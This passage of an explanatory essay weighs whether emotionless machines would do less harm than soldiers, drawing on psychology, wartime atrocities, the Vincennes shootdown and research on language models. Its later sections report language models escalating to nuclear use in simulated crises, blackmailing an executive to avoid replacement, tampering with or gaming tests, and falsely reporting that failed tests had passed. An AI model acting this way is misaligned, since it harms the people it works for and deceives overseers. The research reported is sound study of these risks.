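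Maia and McClelland (2004) objected that the healthy players had known more than the researchers realised. In the 1997 study, the researchers had asked broad questions, such as what the player knew about the game. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. This knowledge could explain their choices without an unconscious bodily signal, though they may still have had one. The objection does not explain why some patients knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway.

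Fellows and Farah (2005) offered a different explanation for the patients' losses. In the original task the bad decks start well, and deck B pays out eight times before its first fine, so a player who learns to like that deck has to unlearn the preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the large fines came early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have more trouble changing their minds than sensing danger.

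Similar patients did better than healthy people in Shiv and colleagues' coin-toss game, where betting was profitable. A simple model shows how one trait could produce both results. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to a dollar lost, compared with a dollar gained. On average, a card from A or B is worth 100 − 125*w*, and a card from C or D is worth 50 − 25*w*. The good decks look better whenever *w* is above 0.5. In the coin toss, a player gains $1.50 or loses $1 with equal probability, so betting looks worthwhile whenever *w* is below 1.5.

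A player who barely notices losses (*w* = 0.3, for example) will choose the bad decks but make the profitable bets, while a player whose *w* rises to 2 after a few losses will choose the good decks but refuse the profitable bets. Sensitivity to losses helps in the card game because a player can learn about deck B from a fine, but can't learn anything about the bet from a lost coin toss.

A computer that set *w* at 1 and kept a record of the cards would do well in both games. The Iowa patients are therefore a poor model of an emotionless machine. They show what can happen when injury damages part of a system that evolved to work with feeling, but a machine can keep track of losses without feeling.

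Real markets are less tidy than card games, and some traders rely on hunches. *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor* (Kandasamy et al., 2016) tested how well 18 male hedge fund traders could sense their own bodies by asking them to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. Counting 60 of 80 beats would score 75 per cent. The traders averaged 78 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for a group of students. Traders with higher scores made more money, and those who had lasted longer in the job tended to score higher.

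This fits Damasio's theory, but 18 men at one firm are a small sample. The researchers did not follow new traders to see who would leave, so years on the job may have improved the traders' scores, rather than higher scores helping them stay in the job. The heartbeat test is also known to be flawed, because people who know their usual pulse can score well by estimating how much time has passed. Traders work with numbers all day and may be better at this than students. The study did not test whether bodily signals improved any trade.

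The result is compatible with Lo and colleagues' finding that day traders with intense emotional reactions did worse. A trader can notice a slight change in his pulse without panicking. The most useful level of emotion may be well above zero but below what many traders feel.

### Fear of punishment

People often obey the law because they fear what will happen if they break it. Human Rights Watch argues that a robot would have no such fear, so the threat of punishment could not influence it unless it understood that it would be punished. It also would not feel remorse if a court punished somebody else for what it had done.

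A robot has less need to fear punishment, because it has no desire for revenge or theft. The people who build and use it do have motives, and the law can still threaten them, but Human Rights Watch doubts that this would work well. A commander might be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon would do, and a programmer who made an honest mistake would have committed no war crime. American law also gives military contractors considerable protection from lawsuits. Replacing a soldier with a robot could therefore remove the person who is easiest to punish without making anyone else much more afraid of punishment.

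Cases where fear of punishment stopped an atrocity are hard to document because few people will admit they would otherwise have committed one. Miklós Horthy, the ruler of Hungary, may be an example. In July 1944 he halted the deportation of Hungary's Jews after trains had carried away more than 430,000 people, most of them to Auschwitz. President Roosevelt had publicly promised to punish everyone who took part. But Horthy also faced American bombing, appeals from the Pope and the King of Sweden, and the prospect of Germany's defeat, so it is unclear how much Roosevelt's threat contributed.

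Police body cameras allow a better test, because they make officers who misbehave more likely to face consequences. In Rialto, California, researchers randomly chose the shifts on which officers would wear cameras, and officers used force about half as often on those shifts. A much larger trial in Washington, DC, with more than 2,000 officers, found no detectable effect. Either the cameras did not make the Washington officers more afraid of punishment, or the added fear had little effect on their behavior.

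### Distress that others can see

A person who is upset can warn others without meaning to. Thompson complained angrily to his superiors after his flight over My Lai, and the officer in charge of the operation then told the ground troops to stop the killing. Thompson's distress was a warning, whereas the official reports described a successful battle.

Visible distress does not always prevent harm. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp ordered a German police battalion of about 500 men to murder the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów. In tears, he offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. According to the historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), more dropped out once the shooting began, but at least 80 per cent of the men assigned to shoot kept going. They killed about 1,500 people.

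Many of the killers were badly shaken afterwards, so their superiors changed the method. In later operations, auxiliaries from other countries did much of the shooting, while the battalion mostly rounded people up and put them on trains to the death camp at Treblinka. The men's distress was a sign that something was wrong, but the commanders treated the distress itself as the problem and made the killing easier to bear.

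This history partly supports both sides. Commanders had to work around distress, which they would not have had to do with machines. But distress saved few lives at Józefów, where almost everybody could see it.

A designer could give a machine some of this function by having it alert a person when it meets a doubtful case. Sparrow objects that recognising a difficult ethical case takes the same judgement as resolving it, so a machine without that judgement will not ask for help when it should. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A robot could ask for help whenever it detects a child, for instance, without understanding why children matter. It would still miss cases its designers did not anticipate, which is where a person's unease is most useful.

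### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Explanations of why leaders have avoided nuclear war since 1945 often include their dread of it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how AI systems would behave in a nuclear crisis by having three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have more capable successors. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves.

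On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to all-out nuclear war. Some nuclear-level actions randomly became more severe than the model had chosen. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

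At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne also reports how often each model reached certain levels:

| Share of games (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or worse | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or worse | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 7 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only because accidents made its choices more severe, while Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats rarely made the opponent back down, and it de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

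The models discussed nuclear weapons mostly as instruments. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His other possible explanations include that the models were trained on the work of Cold War strategists who treated small nuclear weapons as usable, and that human restraint may be weaker than it appears, because no leader has yet faced enough pressure to break it.

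The game's design makes it hard to choose between these explanations. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The rules had no separate penalty for killing millions of people. A player who wanted to win therefore had good reason to escalate, with or without dread, and a human who knew it was only a game might have done the same.

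Payne also gave the leaders personalities. One worried about looking weak, while the other was unpredictable, ambitious and willing to take large risks. In some scenarios, the aggressor was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that acted boldly may just have been following the role it was given.

No people played the same game for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but models differ from experts in many ways besides lacking dread.

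A lack of dread also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under a deadline, since that lack was presumably the same with or without one. Without a deadline, the model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training had taught the model restraint, which it abandoned when the alternative was certain defeat. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change, but the result is a reason to doubt that a machine with no life to lose will stay steady when time is short.

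A better test would keep the model and the game the same and change only the dread. Anthropic's researchers have come closer to this by directly adjusting a "nervous" state inside a model.

### The same emotions in a massacre

Emotions that restrain people can also make them kill. Compassion for one's own side, for example, can easily become hatred of the other. Two days before the My Lai massacre, a booby trap killed a popular sergeant in the company that carried it out. The company held a memorial service for him the day before the attack. Its captain then briefed the men, and many understood him to be offering a chance for revenge. They would not have wanted revenge if they had not cared about the men they had lost.

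Leaders can deliberately provoke fear and disgust. Before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, radio broadcasters appealed to disgust by calling the Tutsi cockroaches, and to fear by warning Hutu listeners that the Tutsi were coming to kill them. A robot without these emotions would not be swayed by such broadcasts, but the people controlling it might be.

Other explanations of atrocities give emotion a smaller role. The International Committee of the Red Cross studied why fighters violate the laws of war. Its report, *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, started from the hypothesis that fighters share humanitarian values but stop feeling responsible for what they do, mainly because they conform to their group and obey orders. If this is right, pity is often present but too weak to overcome obedience. Removing emotion would not reduce obedience, and a machine that followed every order would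 be worse than most soldiers.

French and Jack point out in *Dehumanizing the Enemy* that for every massacre like My Lai, there are thousands of engagements in which troops obey the law. Soldiers who can feel both pity and rage therefore behave lawfully most of the time. Pity may explain some of this restraint, but so may discipline. According to a quotation at the front of a longer version of the ICRC study, soldiers' restraint comes entirely from discipline, and the orders behind it "can change any day". Mercy is most valuable when orders no longer require restraint.

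If mercy disappeared, the loss would depend partly on how many people it takes to stop a crime. If each of 30 soldiers independently had a 5 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, the chance that at least one would refuse would be about 79 per cent. One refusal might be enough to expose the crime, as Thompson's protest helped to do. At Józefów, though, dozens of men dropped out and the killing continued. Soldiers also watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and the real chance of at least one refusal could be much lower.

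People usually cannot discard their rage and keep their pity, but Arkin hopes that a designer can do this for a robot. The case for emotion is therefore strongest against machines that have nothing in place of pity, and against rulers who would not want to add a substitute. It is weaker where a clear rule would forbid the act that pity would prevent, or where no civilians are nearby.

### The Geneva conference

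Governments have not agreed on how much of this decision to leave to machines. In November 2026, countries met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted them to open negotiations on binding rules that year. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

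*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations, and that nearly 100 supported talks on a binding ban. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia did so. Activists also blamed the United States. The conference's chair nevertheless described the outcome as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument, while Human Rights Watch called it disappointing.

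On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would cover the robot facing a child with a gun, but it could allow some uses that Sparrow considers more defensible, such as attacks on submarines.

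## The case that failures change form, and three readings of the USS Vincennes

Arkin and Human Rights Watch disagree about whether a machine without emotion would do less harm than a soldier. Many safety engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, take a third view. They think removing emotion changes which failures occur, how easily people notice them and how far they spread. The journalist Kelsey Atherton similarly argues in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that automation can reduce human error but also introduces new kinds of mistakes.

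### One fault in several weapons

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) shows how the same fault can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a weapon's software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has already chosen. If it hits the wrong one, the crew can stop firing. The Harpy, a drone that crashes into radars, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a friendly radar, though it can destroy only one. A drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of missiles.

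A software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every other weapon of that type. Scharre's examples include the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, when the computers in eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. He thinks people are safer in this respect because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at once. This seems right, but a shared fear can still lead many people to make the same kind of mistake, as fear of the plastic-bullet cannon did with police officers.

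Scharre compares weapons that wait for a person's approval with weapons that do not, so emotion plays little part in his argument. A machine that felt fear would be just as dangerous as one that did not if nobody could stop it.

### Four factors in expected harm

One can turn these concerns into a quantity. Over a given period,

expected harm = *F* × *N* × *H* × *U*

where *F* is the number of separate failures, *N* is the number of agents that each failure affects, *H* is the harm that each affected agent would do if nobody intervened, and *U* is the share of that harm that nobody stops in time. All four are averages, and multiplying them gives the exact answer only if they vary independently. If the failures that affect the most agents are also the hardest to stop, the true figure is higher.

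Suppose human air-defence crews have ten failures a year. Each involves one crew and would kill two people, but supervisors prevent half of the deaths, so 10 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 10 people die a year. Machines then replace the crews and fail only once a year, but the failure affects 20 copies of the machine. If everything else stays the same, 20 people die a year, twice as many as before, even though failures are a tenth as frequent. If supervisors could prevent four fifths of the deaths instead of half, eight people would die, and the machines would be slightly safer than the crews.

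*F* counts each failure once, however many agents it affects. A researcher who measures errors per agent has already counted all 20 copies and should not multiply by *N*. If the number of errors per agent stays the same, sharing errors across agents only makes them occur together. That still matters if harm grows faster than the number of errors, as it would if a government might accept an apology for one lost aircraft but not for 20 lost in an hour.

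Emotion can affect all four factors. Fear increased wrong shootings in the cannon experiment, so removing it should lower *F*, unless the machine introduces failures of its own. A soldier who sees that he has shot a child may stop in horror, while a machine with the same wrong information may shoot again. A panicking soldier may also keep firing. Panic can raise *N* by spreading through a unit, but copies of a program can share a fault without any contact. A supervisor can hear from a person's shaking voice that something is wrong, while a machine may give wrong answers in the same form as right ones. But a frightened supervisor may not check either the person or the machine.

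### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect some failures no matter how calm the operators are. He argued that accidents are "normal", meaning unavoidable in the long run, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

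His best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve opened as pressure rose, then stuck, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes, and calmer operators would have had the same misleading lights.

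Even a very rare failure becomes likely with enough use. If a system has a one in 100,000 chance of failing each time it runs, it has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100,000 runs. But the same arithmetic applies to soldiers. And a theory that predicts that an accident will happen eventually is consistent with a safe record of any length. Perrow's argument is a good reason to expect machines to fail, but it does not show that they fail more often than people.

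Other researchers think some organisations can keep such systems safe by training people well, learning from small failures and deferring to experienced operators. They point to the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) objects that both schools begin too late, when a military is already using a system. He cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage.

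Contractors usually write military software in a waterfall sequence, in which they fix the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver. Users comment mostly near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. Ding argues that this leads to confusing displays and leaves designers unaware of how people will use the system. It can also leave known faults in service, as happened before a missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in 1991.

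Ding supports this with three accidents and one success. The success is the software the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which its programmers had developed in repeated rounds. All four cases are American, and he did not count the waterfall projects that never led to an accident, so his evidence is better for showing how bad design causes accidents than how often it does.

### The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655

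Arkin uses one of Ding's accidents to argue for robots. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:47 GMT, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route took it towards the ship.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and shows the crew the results. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry and compared the system's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The table follows the timeline in Fogarty (1988), *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*. Distances are in nautical miles.

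| Time (GMT) | Distance and altitude on the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, just after take-off | Labelled the plane "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military code and an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and continued to send warnings |
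| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began telling the captain that the plane was descending; he decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched two missiles |

The missiles hit the plane eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and still climbing. All 290 people on board died.

The report of an F-14 came from a misread identification signal. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers radio queries with a code. Flight 655 sent only 6760, a type of code that civilian planes use. But one operator's display showed 1100, a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the operator had selected the airliner on his screen but left his receiver set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the 1100 code, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

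The crew missed two chances to correct the mistake. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the timetable but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the plane was late. Then an officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers III, that the plane might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

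Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the plane, while also directing the gun battle. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and equipment around the control room. The crew warned the plane repeatedly by radio. The pilot probably was not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic control.

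### Stress and scenario fulfilment

Fogarty had to explain why the crew reported that the plane was descending when the ship's data showed a steady climb. He asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and they suggested scenario fulfilment. On this account, the petty officer who passed information to the senior officers became convinced that the plane was an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. He also thought that an officer above him was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead.

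Much of the record supports this. The petty officer's screen showed the plane climbing while he reported that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The officer advising Rogers passed the reports on without looking at the altitude on his own screen. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as commander of American forces in the region, wrote that the reports must have sounded "increasingly hysterical". The petty officer's superiors could therefore hear his distress, but it did not lead the adviser to check the altitude.

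The record partly supports Arkin's claim that robots need not fail in this way, because Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

But Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the petty officer may have called out the plane's distance, which was decreasing, and others mistook it for altitude. Crist described the supposed descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate a listener would get by mistaking miles for thousands of feet. The crew's memories are also unreliable. Several remembered the plane at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, but according to the tapes it did not drop to that height until 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

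The crew's expectations came from experience as well as fear. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military planes and only two were airliners. A calm agent that learned from those challenges would also have expected a military plane. The sample was misleading because ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so it left out most of the more than 1,000 commercial flights that crossed the region every week.

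### Display and software design

Ding thinks the crew's mistakes began with the design of Aegis. The large screens that Rogers watched did not show altitude. The smaller screens did, but they did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, recalled shouting at his boss in the 1970s because he wanted the display to show the rate of change in altitude. Jaffe also said the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

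Testing did not expose the problem. According to Ding, government auditors reported three weeks after the shootdown that crews in Aegis trials could predict the direction, timing and type of the mock attack. The auditors had done their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight is less likely to have influenced them.

The airliner's track number may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then Aegis changed this to 4131 to match the number used by another ship, the USS Sides. In a later reconstruction that Ding describes, the system then gave 4474 to an American plane landing on a carrier, so anyone who checked the old number would have been told about a descending aircraft. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft having the same number at the same time, but the reconstruction requires only that the system reused the number. His timeline shows that an operator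 called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to a plane 110 miles away. Nobody has shown that the reused number caused the reports of a descent.

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate. He still recommended considering whether to show altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the identification receiver follow the selected aircraft. Ding points out that the 153-page official report never mentions RCA. The Pentagon acted on both explanations. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the department planned new displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators.

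Design cannot fully explain the error, because the adviser's screen showed the correct altitude, and checking it twice would have revealed that the aircraft was climbing. Stress may be why he did not look. A display that people can read only when calm is a poor design for a warship, so the design can be at fault even if stress also did harm.

### Whether another crew would have held fire

The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same plane. Their captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat because it was not going to pass close to his ship, he had detected no radar signals from it, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The last reason would have applied even if the plane had been an F-14.

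Carlson's judgement suggests that a calmer crew might have held fire. But he was not in a gun battle, the plane was not heading for him, and his frigate had simpler equipment and no Aegis system. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of calm from the effects of position and equipment design.

Carlson himself blamed aggression. The Los Angeles Times article *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes him as saying that restraint was not the ship's "long suit" and that other officers called it "Robo Cruiser". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* adds that a month before the shootdown, the previous captain of the Sides had urged de-escalation during a confrontation with an Iranian warship, and headquarters had ordered the Vincennes to back off. Rogers's book gives a different date for the confrontation and presents him as cautious.

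If Carlson is right, more fear might have helped, because a captain more afraid of starting a fight might have kept away from the gunboats, which Ding says the Vincennes met inside Iranian waters. However, headquarters had sent the ship to investigate, gunboats had fired on its helicopter, and Rogers had permission to attack them. He also showed some restraint over the plane. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because his crew had detected no radar signals from it.

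Fear could also have pushed him to fire. A year earlier, the crew of the USS Stark had not fired at an Iraqi plane, and its missiles killed 37 of them. Suppose an attack on the Vincennes would have killed as many, and the plane might instead have been an airliner carrying 290 people. By the formula used earlier for a figure in a doorway, Rogers would have needed to be about 89 per cent sure that he faced an attacker before firing. He may well have been that sure, because his officers had told him that the plane was an F-14. The certainty he demanded would have risen with fear of killing passengers and fallen with fear for his crew.

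It is also unclear how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they probably did not determine the decision to fire, because a climbing plane at that distance could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, a calmer crew or a better altitude display might not have saved the passengers. A machine with the correct altitude might also have fired if its rules required it to attack any unidentified plane that came within ten miles and ignored warnings.

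### What remains in dispute

A single shootdown cannot show how often machines would fail in the same position, or how often people do. To compare them, one would have to answer several questions that are still open:

- Do current AI agents really lack states that work like fear or anger?
- Do human supervisors notice a machine's errors in time to stop them?
- How many of those errors come from faults in the instructions, goals or data that people supplied?
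- Does a machine make the same error every time the same kind of case comes up, where people would vary?
- How often does one error strike many copies at once?

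## Whether current AI agents are free of emotion-like states

Whether current AI agents are free of emotion-like states depends on the kind of agent. Fixed-rule automation does the same thing after 20 losses as after none, and a classifier applies the same criteria regardless of how many cases it has processed or how they went. A language-model agent's next action, however, depends on everything written so far in the task, including the record of its own failures.

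Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives a reason to expect something like emotion in these agents. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and it predicts better if it represents emotion, since an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. They cannot specify the character's behavior in every situation, so the model may rely on what it learned about people, including how desperate people act.

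### Finding an emotion inside a model

Each layer of a language model turns every word it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's researchers searched the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions of Claude have since surpassed, for patterns that correspond to emotions.

They began with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid", "happy" and "brooding", and had Claude write short stories in which characters experienced each one. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes the scale: 100 topics and 12 stories for every pairing of topic and emotion, or 205,200 stories in all. The researchers fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion *e* they then calculated

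*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*

where *m*ₑ is the average activation over the stories about that emotion and *m* is the average over all 171 emotions. Every emotion had the same topics, so differences between topics mostly cancel out. Finally, the researchers removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The result, *v*ₑ, is a direction. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, which averaged (5, 2) in stories about desperation and (3, 2) in all stories. The "desperate" direction would be the difference, (2, 0), and the first number would be a rough measure of desperation.

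A direction might accompany a behaviour without causing it. Researchers test this by steering the model. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs, or subtract it, and see whether the behaviour changes.

The directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user told Claude he had taken the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice, and the researchers varied only the dose. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active, before Claude began its reply.

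### Blackmail and cheating

In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it with another system, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs, though the released version rarely does so. The "desperate" direction rose sharply as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail.

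According to Goldenberg and Gross (2026) in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, steering a model towards "desperate" raised its blackmail rate to as high as 72 per cent, and steering it towards "calm" lowered the rate to zero.

The researchers also set programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow, so it wrote code that exploited a property shared by all the test lists. This code passed the tests but would not work for lists in general. The "desperate" direction rose after each failure and subsided once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it, which confirmed that the state affected the model's behavior.

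An agent can sound emotionless while something that works like desperation is changing its behaviour. When the researchers added "desperate", the model cheated more, but in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Subtracting "calm" increased cheating by about as much and also produced outbursts in capital letters.

### Removing nervousness

Turning down the "nervous" direction also raised the blackmail rate, and Anthropic's researchers suggest that this removed the model's hesitation. Payne's nuclear games did not isolate the effect of lacking dread from the other differences between a model and a statesman. Anthropic's experiment kept the model and scenario the same, so the increase in blackmail came from reducing nervousness.

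This complicates Arkin's plan to leave fear out of a robot. People might call both nervousness and desperation "fear", but turning down nervousness increased blackmail, while turning down desperation reduced it. A designer who removed "fear" as a whole would change both, which could make blackmail more or less common overall. Turning down nervousness also had a different effect from adding "calm", which made blackmail rarer.

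Anger had a less regular effect. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail might have mistaken this for an improvement.

However, subtracting an emotion's direction from a model's activations is not quite the same as removing the emotion. It can push activations to levels that never occur naturally, and because directions overlap, reducing "nervous" may also increase something like boldness. The result comes from one early snapshot of one model in artificial scenarios. Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels nervous or desperate.

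### Tests on other models

Hollowell repeated the extraction on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. The main dimension along which its emotion directions differed had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 in Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. The structure is therefore not peculiar to Claude, and seems to come largely from learning to predict text.

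But Hollowell also found much of this structure in Gemma's starting representations of single words, before any layer had processed them. A model can evidently encode this structure among emotion words without being in an emotional state, so the structure alone is weak evidence of one. Neither of these replications used steering.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, put Gemma 3 12B in a blackmail scenario. The model blackmailed in 67 per cent of runs without steering, 13 per cent when steered towards calm and 80 per cent when steered towards desperation. The fall is unlikely to be chance, but with only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the rise amounts to two or three extra runs and could easily be. Steering along a second direction, which predicted whether the model was about to blackmail, had almost no effect, even though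 that direction largely overlapped with the "desperate" one. Finding a state that predicts misconduct therefore doesn't guarantee that steering it will change the model's behaviour.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough test. They built a direction called "task badness" from stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano, that went well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and avoided emotional words. The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, programming tasks with contradictory tests. It could pass only by tampering with the tests, which the instructions forbade.

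On one task the model cheated in 97 per cent of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut this to 39 per cent, and subtracting the same amount of desperation cut it to 64 per cent. Subtracting nostalgia, which should be unrelated to programming, also cut it, to 83 per cent, so part of the effect may not be specific to distress. On another task, adding task badness raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent.

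With the moderate subtraction, the model still identified the contradiction between the tests but kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting larger amounts had a different effect. The table gives the amount subtracted as a share of the overall size of the model's activations.

| Amount subtracted | Runs in which the model cheated | Replies that pointed out the contradiction, in other runs |
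|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 99% |
| 37.5% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% |

When the intervention was largest, the model repeatedly reported in 13 of 20 runs that the test had passed, even just after receiving a message that it had failed. It had stopped cheating because it no longer registered failure. In Simon's terms, the researchers had switched off an alarm along with the panic it caused. This is some of the clearest evidence for the view that failures change form, because the same intervention stopped the cheating and caused the false reports.

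Task badness also rose without steering over the ten turns before Qwen cheated, and afterwards it fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks. But this rise was only about a tenth as large as the moderate steering dose, so it probably accounts for only part of the cheating.

Other models behaved differently. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness cut cheating from about 19 to 4 per cent, but adding it did not increase cheating. Runs that failed without cheating also showed as much of the state as runs that cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, steering worked on one task but had no effect on another, where the instructions left it unclear whether the shortcut was forbidden.

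### Whether these states are emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept Anthropic's experiments but not the term "functional emotions". On their account, an emotion involves interpreting a situation and then reorganising how one thinks. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to flee, and it lasts as long as the danger does. Claude's emotion directions change what it writes, but the model performs the same fixed sequence of computations whichever direction is active. They conclude that Anthropic found concepts of emotions rather than emotions themselves.

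*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that steering cannot settle whether a model has emotion-like states. A model uses its concept of desperation to predict text, so strengthening the concept should produce text in which someone acts desperately. A state that tracked the system's own history would be better evidence.

Task badness partly meets this demand. It rose as Qwen's own attempts failed, fell after Qwen cheated, and affected how soon Qwen gave up on honest solutions. But Anthropic also found that the directions mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, which favours the critics. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions for a while and may then return to Claude's.

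Claude and Qwen appear to have functional emotions if the term means any internal state that shapes behaviour as an emotion would, but probably not by Goldenberg and Gross's stricter standard. Either way, repeated failure can change what an agent does, which is a practical problem for anyone choosing one for dangerous work.

### Language models under pressure

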